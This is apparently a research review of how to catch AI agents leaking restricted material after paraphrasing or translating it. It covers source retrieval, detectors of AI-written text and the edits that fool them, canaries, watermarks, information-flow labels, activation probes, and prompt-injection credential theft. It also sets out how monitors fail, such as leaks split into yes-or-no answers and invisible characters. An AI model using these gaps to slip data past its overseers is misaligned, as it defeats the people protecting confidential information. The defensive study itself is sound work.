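Thirteen experts searched for earlier work that each document resembled and scored the resemblance from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the document's method matched that of one or two earlier papers point for point, and a 4 meant much of it combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. Twelve documents, or 24%, kept a score of 4 or 5 after this check. Including another six that scored 4 or 5 but that the original authors did not confirm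 would bring the share to 36%.

One proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what was a "weighted adjacency matrix" in an earlier paper. The names differed, but each step of the proposed method had a counterpart in the paper. Reviewers in a previous study read this proposal without noticing the match, probably because they were asked to judge its novelty and feasibility and were not told to look for a source.

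Telling experts to presume plagiarism can also lead them to overestimate it. In four cases, the original authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI borrows more than people do.

Borrowing also doesn't show that a model meant to hide anything. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that models repeat published ideas without credit because of how they generate text, whatever the user intends. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a paper that already contained the main contribution of the proposal the models were about to write. Of the 175 usable proposals, 137 acknowledged that the paper was relevant, but only 61 correctly credited it with the contribution. Seventy-one proposals claimed some other new element, but the same paper already covered 37 of those.

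### Finding the source and judging it

To test automatic checkers, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o paraphrase 480 papers into new-looking proposals. They then gave each proposal to two language models under three conditions. The table shows how often the models detected the copying.

| Model | Source paper supplied | Search of Semantic Scholar | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
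| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |

Semantic Scholar is a search engine for research papers. The models did much better when they didn't have to find the source themselves, and Gupta and Pruthi conclude that retrieval is the weak point. GPT-4o may have scored higher partly because it had written the copies. Neither Turnitin, the plagiarism checker many universities use, nor OpenScholar, a literature search system with 45 million papers, detected any in a sample of 36 proposals.

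But every proposal in this test was a copy, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 95 recent papers into 380 proposals, using four levels of disguise, and gave each checker a pool of up to 20 papers. They added the missing control by running every test once with the source in the pool and once without it.

The proposal generator that Gupta and Pruthi had used came with a checker, which rejected all 380 proposals when the source was present. It also rejected 359 when the source was absent, so its verdict hardly depended on finding a copy. A keyword-overlap check missed most copies. It was tested on 100 papers at each of four levels of change, and it caught 90 at the lightest level and none at the other three.

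In these small pools, BM25 ranked the true source first practically every time for a group of 347 disguised proposals, even though the proposals shared almost no runs of six words with their sources. But some paper always ranks first, whether or not the proposal copies it, so the ranking alone can't show whether a proposal is a copy. Using BM25's score to decide that was much harder. A threshold on the highest score caught copies at a rate only 57 percentage points higher than the rate at which it wrongly rejected new ideas.

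Liu and colleagues built a checker called ClaimNov to make that judgement. It extracts one to four main claims from a proposal and uses embeddings to find similar claims in earlier papers. A small language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A stronger model then reads the claims, ratings and abstracts and decides whether any paper already does what the proposal describes.

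ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 copies and identified the right source for 366 of them. With the source removed, it rejected only 18. When the stronger model was given the eight closest abstracts without the analysis of claims, it caught 373 copies but also rejected 57 proposals whose source was absent.

These results come from a search among 20 papers, which is far easier than finding one document among 100,000. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, ClaimNov still caught all 40 of the most lightly disguised copies, but the number of the most heavily disguised copies it caught fell from 35 to 28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the disguised proposals and gave the final verdicts, which may have made the copies easier or harder for it to judge.

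ClaimNov is designed to accept a new proposal that builds on one old idea, since most research does so. A leak monitor has a different goal, because for the payments company, even one restricted idea in an otherwise original guide is a leak.

Liu and colleagues created 100 proposals of this mixed kind by adding the main contribution of an earlier paper to a new idea. ClaimNov accepted 91, as intended, and ranked the borrowed paper first for 25. BM25 ranked it first for 74, compared with 7 for embeddings of the whole proposal. BM25's lead over embeddings is partly due to the study design, because the researchers had chosen papers that an embedding search ranked between 5th and 15th for the new idea alone. Still, an embedding of a whole document can obscure one borrowed point, which is another reason to search by sentence.

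### Translated text

A German version of the agent's sentence might read "Zwischen zwei Versuchen dürfen höchstens 47 Minuten liegen, sonst kennt die Bank den Idempotenzschlüssel nicht mehr." It shares only "47" and the word "bank" with the English design note. That leaves BM25 very little to match on, since "bank" probably appears in a large share of a payments company's documents.

A monitor could translate all outgoing text into English before searching. The translation would still differ from the original wording, but BM25 could again match terms such as "idempotency key". The monitor could instead use embeddings from a multilingual model, which place a sentence and its translation close together.

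*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) proposes comparing what an agent has read with what it sends, first by shared wording and then by embeddings. The method also splits long sources into groups of sentences, so that a small borrowed part isn't obscured by the rest. It is meant to cover translation as well as paraphrase, but its embedding model was developed mainly with English text, so a company would need to test it on the languages its agents can write. The 2025 and 2026 PAN tests contained no translated copies, so they can't be used to estimate how much translation would reduce accuracy.

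### Data-loss prevention

Companies already use data-loss-prevention tools to inspect emails, uploads and other outgoing data for confidential content. According to *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, from the SANS Technology Institute, most detection in these products relies on keywords or regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings such as card numbers.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that checks a payments company's prompts for personal and payment data before they reach an outside AI provider. It can block a prompt, mask the sensitive parts or replace them with realistic substitutes. Its designers state that detection is probabilistic and reduces exposure but does not guarantee that nothing gets through. Such a filter might catch a customer's card number in the agent's guide, but the sentence about the 47-minute limit contains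 no personal or payment data for it to detect.

Document fingerprinting comes closer to tracing paraphrased text to its source. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention* lets a customer upload a confidential document, fingerprints it, and flags outgoing text whose similarity to the document passes a minimum percentage.

Classic fingerprinting turns runs of words into numbers, as MOSS does with runs of code tokens. Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013) point out in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* that changing a single character changes the number for every run that contains it. Their alternative allows gaps between the words in a group and sorts each group alphabetically. For example, "retry delays" and "delays between retry attempts" both produce the pair "delays, retry".

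Their method also ignores word groups that occur in several non-confidential documents, so a standard signature or disclaimer doesn't trigger an alert. Shapira and colleagues report that it works better than ordinary fingerprinting. But a language model can change far more than word order. With groups of three words, the method would probably still miss the agent's sentence about idempotency keys, because the original terms that remain are too far apart.

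No one appears to have published a test of a commercial data-loss-prevention product on confidential documents paraphrased by a language model. The nearest evidence comes from PAN 2025, where the word-overlap program, which was not a commercial product, had a recall of 0.05. A company could test its own tool on paraphrases of its documents, and on independently written texts about the same subjects to measure false alarms.

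## How paraphrase affects detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The payments company already knows that its agent wrote the customer guide, and wants to find out where the content came from. Even a perfect detector would flag every honest guide the agent writes, as well as the one that reveals the 47-minute limit.

These detectors matter here because they are the best-documented case of how paraphrase affects detection, and because a company testing a leak monitor could easily repeat the mistakes researchers made in testing them.

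Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, examined how the origin of the content affects detection. They had four small open models rewrite 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages). The models also wrote their own texts and then rewrote those. The table shows how many texts two well-known detectors caught, at thresholds that flagged 1% of the human originals.

| Original author | Rewriting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
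|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | None | 91% | 94% |
| AI model | By the same model | 78% | 83% |
| Person | By an AI model | 31% | 15% |

An agent that disguises an engineer's design note by paraphrasing it is rewriting human text, and both detectors missed most of the human text that models had rewritten. The text's human origin may not be the only reason they missed it, since the models changed human texts more heavily than their own.

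### Two kinds of detector

Likelihood-based detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity averages how surprising the actual tokens are:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ ln(probability of each token, given the ones before it)

Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a language model assigns to a text's tokens. Language models favour likely words, so their text usually has a lower log-perplexity than human text. Paraphrasing can raise it. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 have a log-perplexity of 1.07. If a paraphrase replaces the third with a word whose probability is 0.01, the log-perplexity rises to 2.07.

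An unusual prompt can make this measure misleading. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer contains many words that are surprising without the prompt, so it looks human-written to a detector that has only the answer.

Binoculars therefore divides the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how much one model's predictions for the same text surprise a closely related model. Cross-perplexity estimates how surprising machine-written text on that subject would be. The capybara text scored 0.73, and Binoculars labels anything below about 0.90 as machine-written.

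Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, introduced, compares the tokens in a text with others that a model might have chosen in the same places:

score = (log-probability of the text − average for the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

If the text's log-probability is −170 and the alternatives average −200 with a standard deviation of 10, the score is 3, which is typical of machine text. Human text usually scores near 0. A paraphrase that lowered the text's log-probability to −190 would reduce the score to 1 if the alternatives stayed the same.

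Trained classifiers learn from examples labelled as human or AI writing. They can use any pattern of vocabulary or style that separates the two groups, but Bao and colleagues note that these classifiers perform worse on text about unfamiliar subjects or from unfamiliar models. RADAR, one such classifier, was trained against a paraphraser designed to evade its detection.

Paraphrase can remove the high-probability words that a likelihood-based detector relies on, or the phrases that a classifier has learned to recognize. But a language model that paraphrases also adds its own high-probability words and stylistic patterns. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model made AI text easier to detect, while heavier rewriting cut one classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

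### DIPPER and the search of stored outputs

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a model called DIPPER to paraphrase whole paragraphs. At a 1% false-positive rate, DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, caught 70.3% of texts by the early model GPT-2 XL before paraphrasing and 4.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing.

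Some detectors were inaccurate even before the text was paraphrased. GPTZero, a commercial product, detected only 7.1% of the original GPT-3.5 texts, and OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of low accuracy.

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which a provider stores everything its model writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider searches this log with BM25 or embeddings, much as in source retrieval, and flags the text if the best match scores above a threshold. The search doesn't depend on how human the text sounds, so the theoretical bound on detecting AI style doesn't apply to it.

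With 15 million stored outputs and a 1% false-positive rate, BM25 found 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection modelled on Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% in one modelled on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure was higher, at 90.0%, with only one million stored outputs.

The payments company could keep a complete log for its agent at little cost, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that even ChatGPT's entire output in 2023 would fill only about five terabytes a month. Suppose a post about retry limits appears on a developers' forum. The company searches the log for the preceding weeks and finds that the agent put a similar passage in a message one Tuesday. The session record shows that the agent had opened the design note that morning. The company still has to compare the message with the note to decide whether the agent copied from the note.

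The search works only if the log contains something similar to the post. If another model wrote the post from the design note, the company might find the message in which the agent sent the note, but not if the agent had encrypted it. Short texts, such as the agent's 17-word sentence about idempotency keys, are also hard to find. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the query had 20 words, and its results levelled off at around 50 words.

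False matches are also possible, because a log of everything the agent wrote includes text it only repeated. If the agent once reproduced a standard software licence, every other copy of that licence will match. The company could reduce these errors by checking matches against public documents.

Repeated paraphrasing also weakens the search. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports a 75% drop in accuracy in one experiment, though it is unclear how much of the original meaning survived.

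The log needs protection because it holds any restricted material the agent wrote down. An agent that could query the search tool could learn which wordings the tool misses. Krishna and colleagues suggest restricting who can use such a tool and how often.

The European Commission's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, published on 10 June 2026, treats logging as an optional addition to metadata and watermarks. The code requires logs to be secure and privacy-preserving but gives little detail on how they should work, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

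### Editing the human texts as well

Krishna and colleagues compared paraphrased AI text with unedited human text, and many later researchers did the same. But people also put their own writing through grammar checkers, translators and paraphrasing tools. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) therefore applied 11 kinds of edit, including DIPPER paraphrase, to both 720 AI texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, a public collection.

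They then scored the texts with nine detectors. For each detector, they chose a threshold that flagged 1% of unedited human texts and used it in every test. The table shows how DIPPER affected five of the nine.

| Detector | AUROC, no edits | AUROC, only AI text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | AI text caught, before and after | Paraphrased human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.81 | 74%, 68% | 14% |
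| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 69%, 59% | 20% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 41%, 18% | 1% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.79 | 24%, 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.65 | 23%, 19% | 7% |

When Shill and Nandi paraphrased only the AI text, Binoculars detected fewer AI texts, but its AUROC rose. This can happen because AUROC is calculated from every pair of human and AI texts, while the detection rate depends only on how many AI texts exceed the threshold.

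Suppose ten human texts score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and a detector flags anything above 10. Seven AI texts score 15 and three score 2.5, so the detector catches seven. The AI text has the higher score in 76 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.76. After paraphrasing, six AI texts score 12.5 and four score 9.5. The detector now catches only six, but AUROC rises to 0.96 because the AI text scores higher in 96 pairs. The four lowest-scoring AI texts are still below the threshold, but they now score higher than nine of the ten human texts.

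Shill and Nandi found that DIPPER similarly made the scores of AI texts more alike, and they conclude that it leaves its own signature. It leaves that signature on human writing too. If paraphrasing adds three points to every human text in the example, AUROC falls back to 0.78 and the detector wrongly flags three of them. In the actual test, Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

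When the researchers repeated the study on another collection, DetectRL, DIPPER raised Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 78%, so its effect on detection depends on the texts. It also raised the share of human texts that Binoculars flagged to 8%. Across both collections, AUROC appeared to improve in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and edit, but none of these improvements was significant once the researchers made the same edits to the human texts.

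Replacing words with synonyms hurt detectors that measure predictability more than those that don't. Replacing about a fifth of the words cut Binoculars' detection rate on RAID from 74% to 30%, because the synonyms were less predictable than the original words. RADAR's rate, which doesn't depend on measuring predictability, fell only from 24% to 16%.

### False accusations and text clean-up

Invisible characters caused the most false positives. They take up no space on screen, so a writer may not know that a document contains them, but they change the tokens a detector receives. When Shill and Nandi inserted them into human texts from RAID, Binoculars flagged 62% as AI-written, and a simple detector that uses only average log-probability flagged 98%. On DetectRL, the simple detector flagged all 1,440 human texts.

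With a larger pair of models, Fast-DetectGPT was more accurate on unedited text, but it flagged almost 100% of human-written texts containing invisible characters as AI-written, up from 2%.

Simple clean-up reverses much of the damage. Shill and Nandi used a program that removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they imitate. It exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters, and the simple detector's false-positive rate fell back to 1%. For texts with look-alike letters, detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level, depending on the detector. For texts with extra spaces, replacing repeated spaces with a single space brought detection back to at least 90% of its original level.

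More thorough clean-up can cause errors. A list of 1,861 character replacements altered 15% of unedited texts, compared with 3% for a list of 47. The longer list led four of the nine detectors to flag more unedited human writing. The payments company should also clean up text before searching it for restricted material, since an invisible character inside "idempotency" could prevent BM25 from matching the word.

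Clean-up can't undo paraphrasing or synonym substitution, because the original words can't be recovered from the new text. Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every text before giving it to Fast-DetectGPT, reasoning that a writer trying to evade detection couldn't control the result. This reduced AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on ordinary AI text, because the paraphraser rewrote both human and AI text in its own style.

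### Newer models

RAID and DetectRL date from 2024, and their AI texts come from older models. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used 92 passages by US federal agencies, each paired with an AI rewrite in a stereotypically polished style. Of these pairs, 54 came from an existing collection, and GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite rewrote the other 38 passages. On these 38, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39, so both usually rated the AI rewrites as more human than the originals.

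The researchers then put all the AI versions through a humanizer, a tool meant to make AI text look human. This raised Binoculars' AUROC on the full set from 0.54 to 0.65 but lowered RADAR's from 0.72 to 0.65. Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to possible answers, did best, with an AUROC of 0.94 before humanizing and 0.86 after, but at its default threshold it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

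Wang and colleagues don't know why the likelihood-based detectors did so badly on the newest rewrites. The prompt asked for an unusually flat, abstract style, and the passages all came from one kind of writing. But GPT-5's paraphrases also hurt detection in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), where every tested method lost more than 10 points of AUROC on AI-written scientific text.

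Paraphrasers trained to evade detectors still defeat them. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 study in which the average detection rate fell to 0.1% at a 1% false-positive rate.

Pooling documents can recover some of the signal. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) presents a method that evaded every detector tested on single documents. However, human and machine writing became distinguishable again as more documents were analysed together. The payments company has plenty of its agent's writing to pool, but doing so would only help it recognise a machine's style, and the 47-minute limit can be stated in one sentence.

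### Testing a monitor on edited innocent work

The payments company can test a leak monitor in the same two-sided way. It could collect public retry functions by programmers who never saw its private code and use them to set the monitor's threshold. It would then have a model rewrite these functions and copies of the private one, using the same instructions, and score all the results at the original threshold. If the monitor flagged 70% of the rewritten copies and only 2% of the rewritten public functions, it would be detecting copying, but if it also flagged 60% of the public functions, it would mostly be detecting the rewriting.

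DetectRL chose a new threshold for each kind of edit in its tests, so its results could not show a rise in false positives. In practice, an operator has to choose a threshold without knowing how an incoming text has been edited.

Training on edited examples carries a similar risk. In *Modeling the Attack*, Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) added edited AI texts to a classifier's training data but left the human texts unedited, which could teach the classifier that editing is a sign of AI. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier still caught only 48.8% of AI texts after sentence-level rewriting. A second version, which also measured how much each text changed when a program standardised it, caught 82.6%. An operator would need to test both on edited human writing before relying on them, especially the second, because it measures signs of editing directly.

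Sağlam and Schmid's tests of JPlag also altered the copies but not the independent solutions. Rewriting the independent solutions too could have raised or lowered their similarity scores, so the reported gaps between the two groups may not apply where an AI agent routinely rewrites innocent code.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same rewritten proposals as innocent cases, with the source removed from the pool. ClaimNov's false-positive rate of about 5% therefore applies to rewritten text.

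## Tracking restricted material before it is rewritten

Code matchers, source retrieval and detectors of AI-written text all examine finished text, so heavier rewriting leaves them less evidence. The payments company controls the files and tools its agent uses, so it can mark restricted material in advance or track what the agent has read, and rely less on what the published text looks like.

### Canaries

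A canary works because it has no reason to appear outside the material where it was planted. For example, the company might put a fake test account, `acct_7Q2XM9`, in a comment inside the private retry function. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so if the same account name appeared in the public library, it would be very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Suppose a company plants a canary, such as a fake account in a code comment, in a private repository. Finding that string elsewhere would show that it had left the repository, but not who moved it, since an engineer could have pasted it, or how much of the function went with it. If no match appears, the company learns little, because an agent that rewrites the function has no reason to keep the fake account. In *Ghost in the Agent*, an exact search found all 15 test leaks in which a canary was the main evidence,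 but such a search works only if the canary arrives unchanged.

A false fact planted in a document can survive rewriting that removes a planted string. For example, the design note might include the false but harmless detail that the bank's test server restarts at 4:17 every Sunday. A summary or a German translation could keep that detail, but the agent might leave it out as irrelevant. The company's engineers would also have to know not to rely on the false detail.

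Chauhan and Revankar calculate how often canaries would catch a thief who wants login credentials. They study prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The agent's prompt contains m real credentials and k planted ones. If the thief takes one at random, and the detector misses a leaked canary with probability β, then:

probability of detection = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

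With two real credentials, six planted ones and a miss rate of 1%, the probability of detecting an agent that takes one credential at random is 6/8 × 0.99, or 74%. Planting 18 instead of six raises it to 89%.

The formula applies only when the thief can't tell real credentials from fake ones. Chauhan and Revankar therefore generate canaries from the character patterns of real credentials in the same format, adding random noise so that no single real credential has much influence on the canaries. But if a comment in the code reveals which credential opens the real database, the thief can take only that one, and the probability of detection can fall to zero.

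The detector caught 99% of leaked canaries in a small test. Searching the output for canaries caught only 30% of a broader set of single-message attacks, with no false alarms.

For a rewritten function, the weak part of the formula is β. If the agent drops or changes nine out of ten canaries while rewriting, six canaries among eight items give a detection probability of about 7.5%, and adding more canaries cannot raise it above 10%.

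### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the mark over a whole text, as a statistical pattern in word choice. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the marking program chooses from the favoured half more often than chance would. Someone who has the key can count the favoured words and calculate:

z = (favoured words − T/2) / √(T/4)

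T is the number of words in the text. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, z is 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. If a paraphrase then disrupts the pattern at half of the positions, the expected number of favoured words falls to 115 and z falls to 2.1, which about one unmarked text in 50 would reach.

Short texts contain too little of the pattern to detect reliably. The agent's advice about idempotency keys is a sentence of 17 words. A mark of the same strength would produce about 11 favoured words in a sentence of that length, but one in six unmarked sentences of the same length has at least that many.

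A detected watermark is evidence of different things depending on who applied it. If a provider marks everything its model writes, the mark can show that the model wrote a text, but the payments company already knows that its own agent wrote the guide. The company would learn more by marking the design note before the agent reads it, because a mark in the published guide would then be evidence that some of the note's wording had survived. This kind of watermark still depends on shared wording, although it can use traces too scattered for an ordinary search to find.

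The PAN workshop tested this use in 2026. Competing systems had to mark existing political speeches and recognise their own marks after PAN had altered the speeches with automated attacks of varying severity. Bevendorff and colleagues ran both steps in a sandbox that keeps no data between them, so a detector couldn't look up the marked originals.

The score is a system's balanced accuracy multiplied by how closely the marked text resembles the original, in wording or in meaning, whichever is higher. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of marked texts that the system recognises and the share of unmarked texts that it correctly identifies as unmarked. According to PAN's *Text Watermarking* results, the winning system had a balanced accuracy of 0.824, compared with 0.720 for a baseline that uses the favoured-word method. Guessing would give 0.5.

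A balanced accuracy of 0.824 could mean that a system recognises 82% of marked texts and wrongly flags 18% of unmarked ones, or that it recognises 65% and wrongly flags none. The second system would be far more useful to a company, but the leaderboard doesn't distinguish between them. It also combines all the attacks, so it gives no figure for paraphrase alone.

The winner changed little of the original wording, whereas the baseline replaced nearly all of it. A company could hardly accept that much rewording in a contract or a technical specification. *EntroBench* (2026) found that ordinary editing by users can substantially weaken a watermark's signal, even when no one is trying to remove it.

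### Labels that follow what the agent has read

Information-flow control attaches a label to each document and passes that label to everything the document could have influenced, without examining the wording.

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) sets out rules for tracking restricted information through ordinary programs. Each stored item has a security class, and the result of a calculation gets a class at least as strict as every input's. For example, adding a public number to a secret one produces a secret number. Information may move only to places whose class is at least as strict as its own.

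*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to agents. One of its labels lists who may read an item, and when two items are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if engineers and auditors may read the retry function, and lawyers and auditors may read the bank contract, only auditors may read a memo that draws on both.

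The table follows the payments agent from Monday to Tuesday, assuming that only engineers may read the private function.

| Step | Who may read what the agent writes next |
|---|---|
| The agent receives its task | Everyone |
| It reads the public library | Everyone |
| It opens the private retry function | Engineers |
| It describes the function in its own words | Engineers |
| It writes a Python version from that description | Engineers |
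| It tries to publish the Python version | The system blocks the upload, because everyone could read it |

Paraphrase can't remove the label on restricted material, because the software assigns labels regardless of wording. It combines the labels on everything in the model's context and attaches the result to whatever the model writes. Passing the text through a second model can't remove the label either. *SPA* (2026) applies such labels to agents that keep information between requests, and it gives an isolated model's output the combined labels of its inputs.

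The gaps in this protection are in the software around the model. For example, labels have to persist between sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* describes an agent that saves a confidential sales forecast to its memory and uses it in a report three days later. A system that keeps labels only during a session would have lost the forecast's label by then, so it could not label the report. Every route into the agent's context also needs a label. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July 2026 would have had none, and neither does anything a model learned from private code during training.

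Tracking can also miss information that a program reveals through its choices. In Denning's example, a program sets b to zero if a is zero. If b started at some other value, anyone who later reads b learns whether a was zero, even though the program never copied a. Similarly, an agent that posts a routine notice only when a private file mentions a merger reveals something about the file, whatever the notice contains.

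Costa and colleagues block direct transfers of labelled data but not leaks through the agent's choice of actions. To prevent those too, they would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything confidential.

### Why labels spread

An agent's label becomes stricter each time it reads something more restricted, and the rules above never relax it. Denning describes systems from the 1970s with the same property. Suppose one task in ten requires a restricted file and the agent keeps its memory between tasks. The chance that it has read nothing restricted is 35% after ten tasks and 12% after 20. Once the agent has read a restricted file, the system blocks all its public contributions, including spelling corrections.

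Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it for groups of agents that share the work. Their main tests used 1,000 artificial tasks, each with 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a restricted label. They measured the fraction of the 20 calls that either introduced the label or ran under it.

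With five agents and four sensitive tool uses, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the restricted share by about five percentage points compared with direct contact, because the coordinator picked up labels from everything it passed on. Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, since each agent has a separate memory. But if every agent can contact every other, the number of links to monitor grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20.

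Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. The payments company could do this by having one agent work on the private repository and another on the public library, with labels on any messages between them. But even the best arrangement in the simulation restricted some harmless work, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove labels.

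In the simplest form of declassification, a person reads the output and approves it. That person still has to solve the original problem of deciding whether the public function reveals anything restricted, but the label narrows the search. If the agent opened 300 of the company's 50,000 private functions, a release of 200 public functions requires 60,000 comparisons instead of 10 million. The small language model that would need almost 22 days for the full search could finish in just over three hours.

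### What labels cost in useful work

Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent could still complete under such rules. They used AgentDojo, a test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and ran the agents on GPT-4o.

FIDES is a system designed to limit the spread of labels. When a tool returns data that would make the agent's label stricter, FIDES stores the data and shows the agent only a name for it. The agent can then tell a tool to send the stored item to a colleague without reading it. If the task requires a summary of the item, the agent can hand it to an isolated model that has no tools. The designers compared FIDES with a basic agent, and the table shows the share of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking the agents.

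| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, the basic agent lost most of its usefulness in banking and Slack. FIDES lost less, but it was less useful to begin with, partly because GPT-4o often confused the names of stored items. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled them better, and current models would probably do better still. The checks did stop every prompt injection in the benchmark, 152 of which had succeeded against the basic agent without checks.

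These figures are an imperfect guide to how much protecting secrets would limit an agent. The study labeled data both by whether it was confidential and by whether it came from an untrusted source, but FIDES hid data only when the source was untrusted. Many of the blocked banking tasks failed because the agent had read an untrusted file rather than a confidential one. Hiding data would also help a coding agent less, because it has to read a function to change it.

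FIDES is also designed to let the isolated model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, though Costa and colleagues did not test this feature. A policy could let such answers pass because each reveals little. But six yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole number of minutes between 1 and 60, so a company that allowed them freely could leak its 47-minute limit.

### More precise labels

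The obvious way to reduce label creep is to keep only the labels of material that influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs reach each tool call and drops the labels of the others. With an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels at a miss rate of 3.9%, measured over whole task runs. An agent trying to smuggle material out would want to cause such misses.

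A company could also label smaller units, such as single functions or paragraphs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of unit size as an open problem, because a model processes text from many sources as one stream.

*Ghost in the Agent* includes 400 scenarios, and in 200 of them material from a source affects a later action. A system modelled on FIDES, which treats a path from source to action as strong evidence, flagged 108 of these but also 106 of the 200 harmless scenarios. Forty of its 92 misses came from four agent frameworks in which it flagged nothing, so the labels may not have worked there.

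The alternative is to audit the action afterwards by comparing its content with the source's. If the two are not similar, a language model is used to assess whether the agent would have done the same had the source contained nothing relevant. The audit flagged 187 of the 200 real flows and only 16 harmless scenarios.

In ten of the audit's 13 misses, the only evidence was similar meaning, mostly after repeated paraphrase. Because the audit examines content, it is more precise than a path label, but rewriting can defeat it. Each run took a quarter of a second on average, so a company could hold each publication until the audit finished.

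### Signals inside the model

A company that runs its own model can look for restricted material before the model writes anything. Chauhan and Revankar do this with an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states, or activations, as input.

The probe reads the last quarter of the model's layers, at positions after both the credentials and the request. These models process text from left to right, so only the internal states at those later positions can reflect both. The state at a credential near the start of the prompt, for example, can't reflect a request that comes later.

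Chauhan and Revankar first recorded these states for 500 ordinary prompts. For a new prompt, they measure how far each layer's state lies from the average:

distance = √( Σ (value − average)² / variance )

The sum includes all the numbers in the state, and dividing by the variance gives less weight to numbers that normally fluctuate. If one number is three standard deviations from its average, another is four away and the rest equal their averages, the distance is 5. A small neural network combines the distances from all the layers into one score.

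This probe outperformed text search and embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.998 on prompts held out from training. It also stayed accurate when attackers asked for the credential in disguised forms that text searches missed, because it takes its reading before the model produces any output.

Together, the probe and the other monitors caught 94% of single-message attacks and flagged 1.8% of innocent prompts. Without access to internal states, the system caught 71% and flagged 0.8%.

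The experiment's setup was quite different from disguised copying, though. It used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and short credentials whose position the researchers knew, and outsiders had to ask for the credential through the prompt. The probe learned to distinguish requests for credentials from other requests.

The payments agent has a legitimate reason to use the private function, so its internal states would presumably reflect that use even when it is behaving honestly. A probe for disguised copying would have to distinguish using the function for the private repository from using it for the public one. Nobody has shown that a probe can do this, and Chauhan and Revankar have not tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

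### A running total of leaked information

An agent can also release a secret in pieces too small to set off an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar's remaining monitor adds up an estimate of what each message reveals. A trained network receives the message together with the real secret and 16 decoys, and assigns each a probability of being the secret behind the message. The score in bits is:

score = log₂(17 × probability assigned to the real secret)

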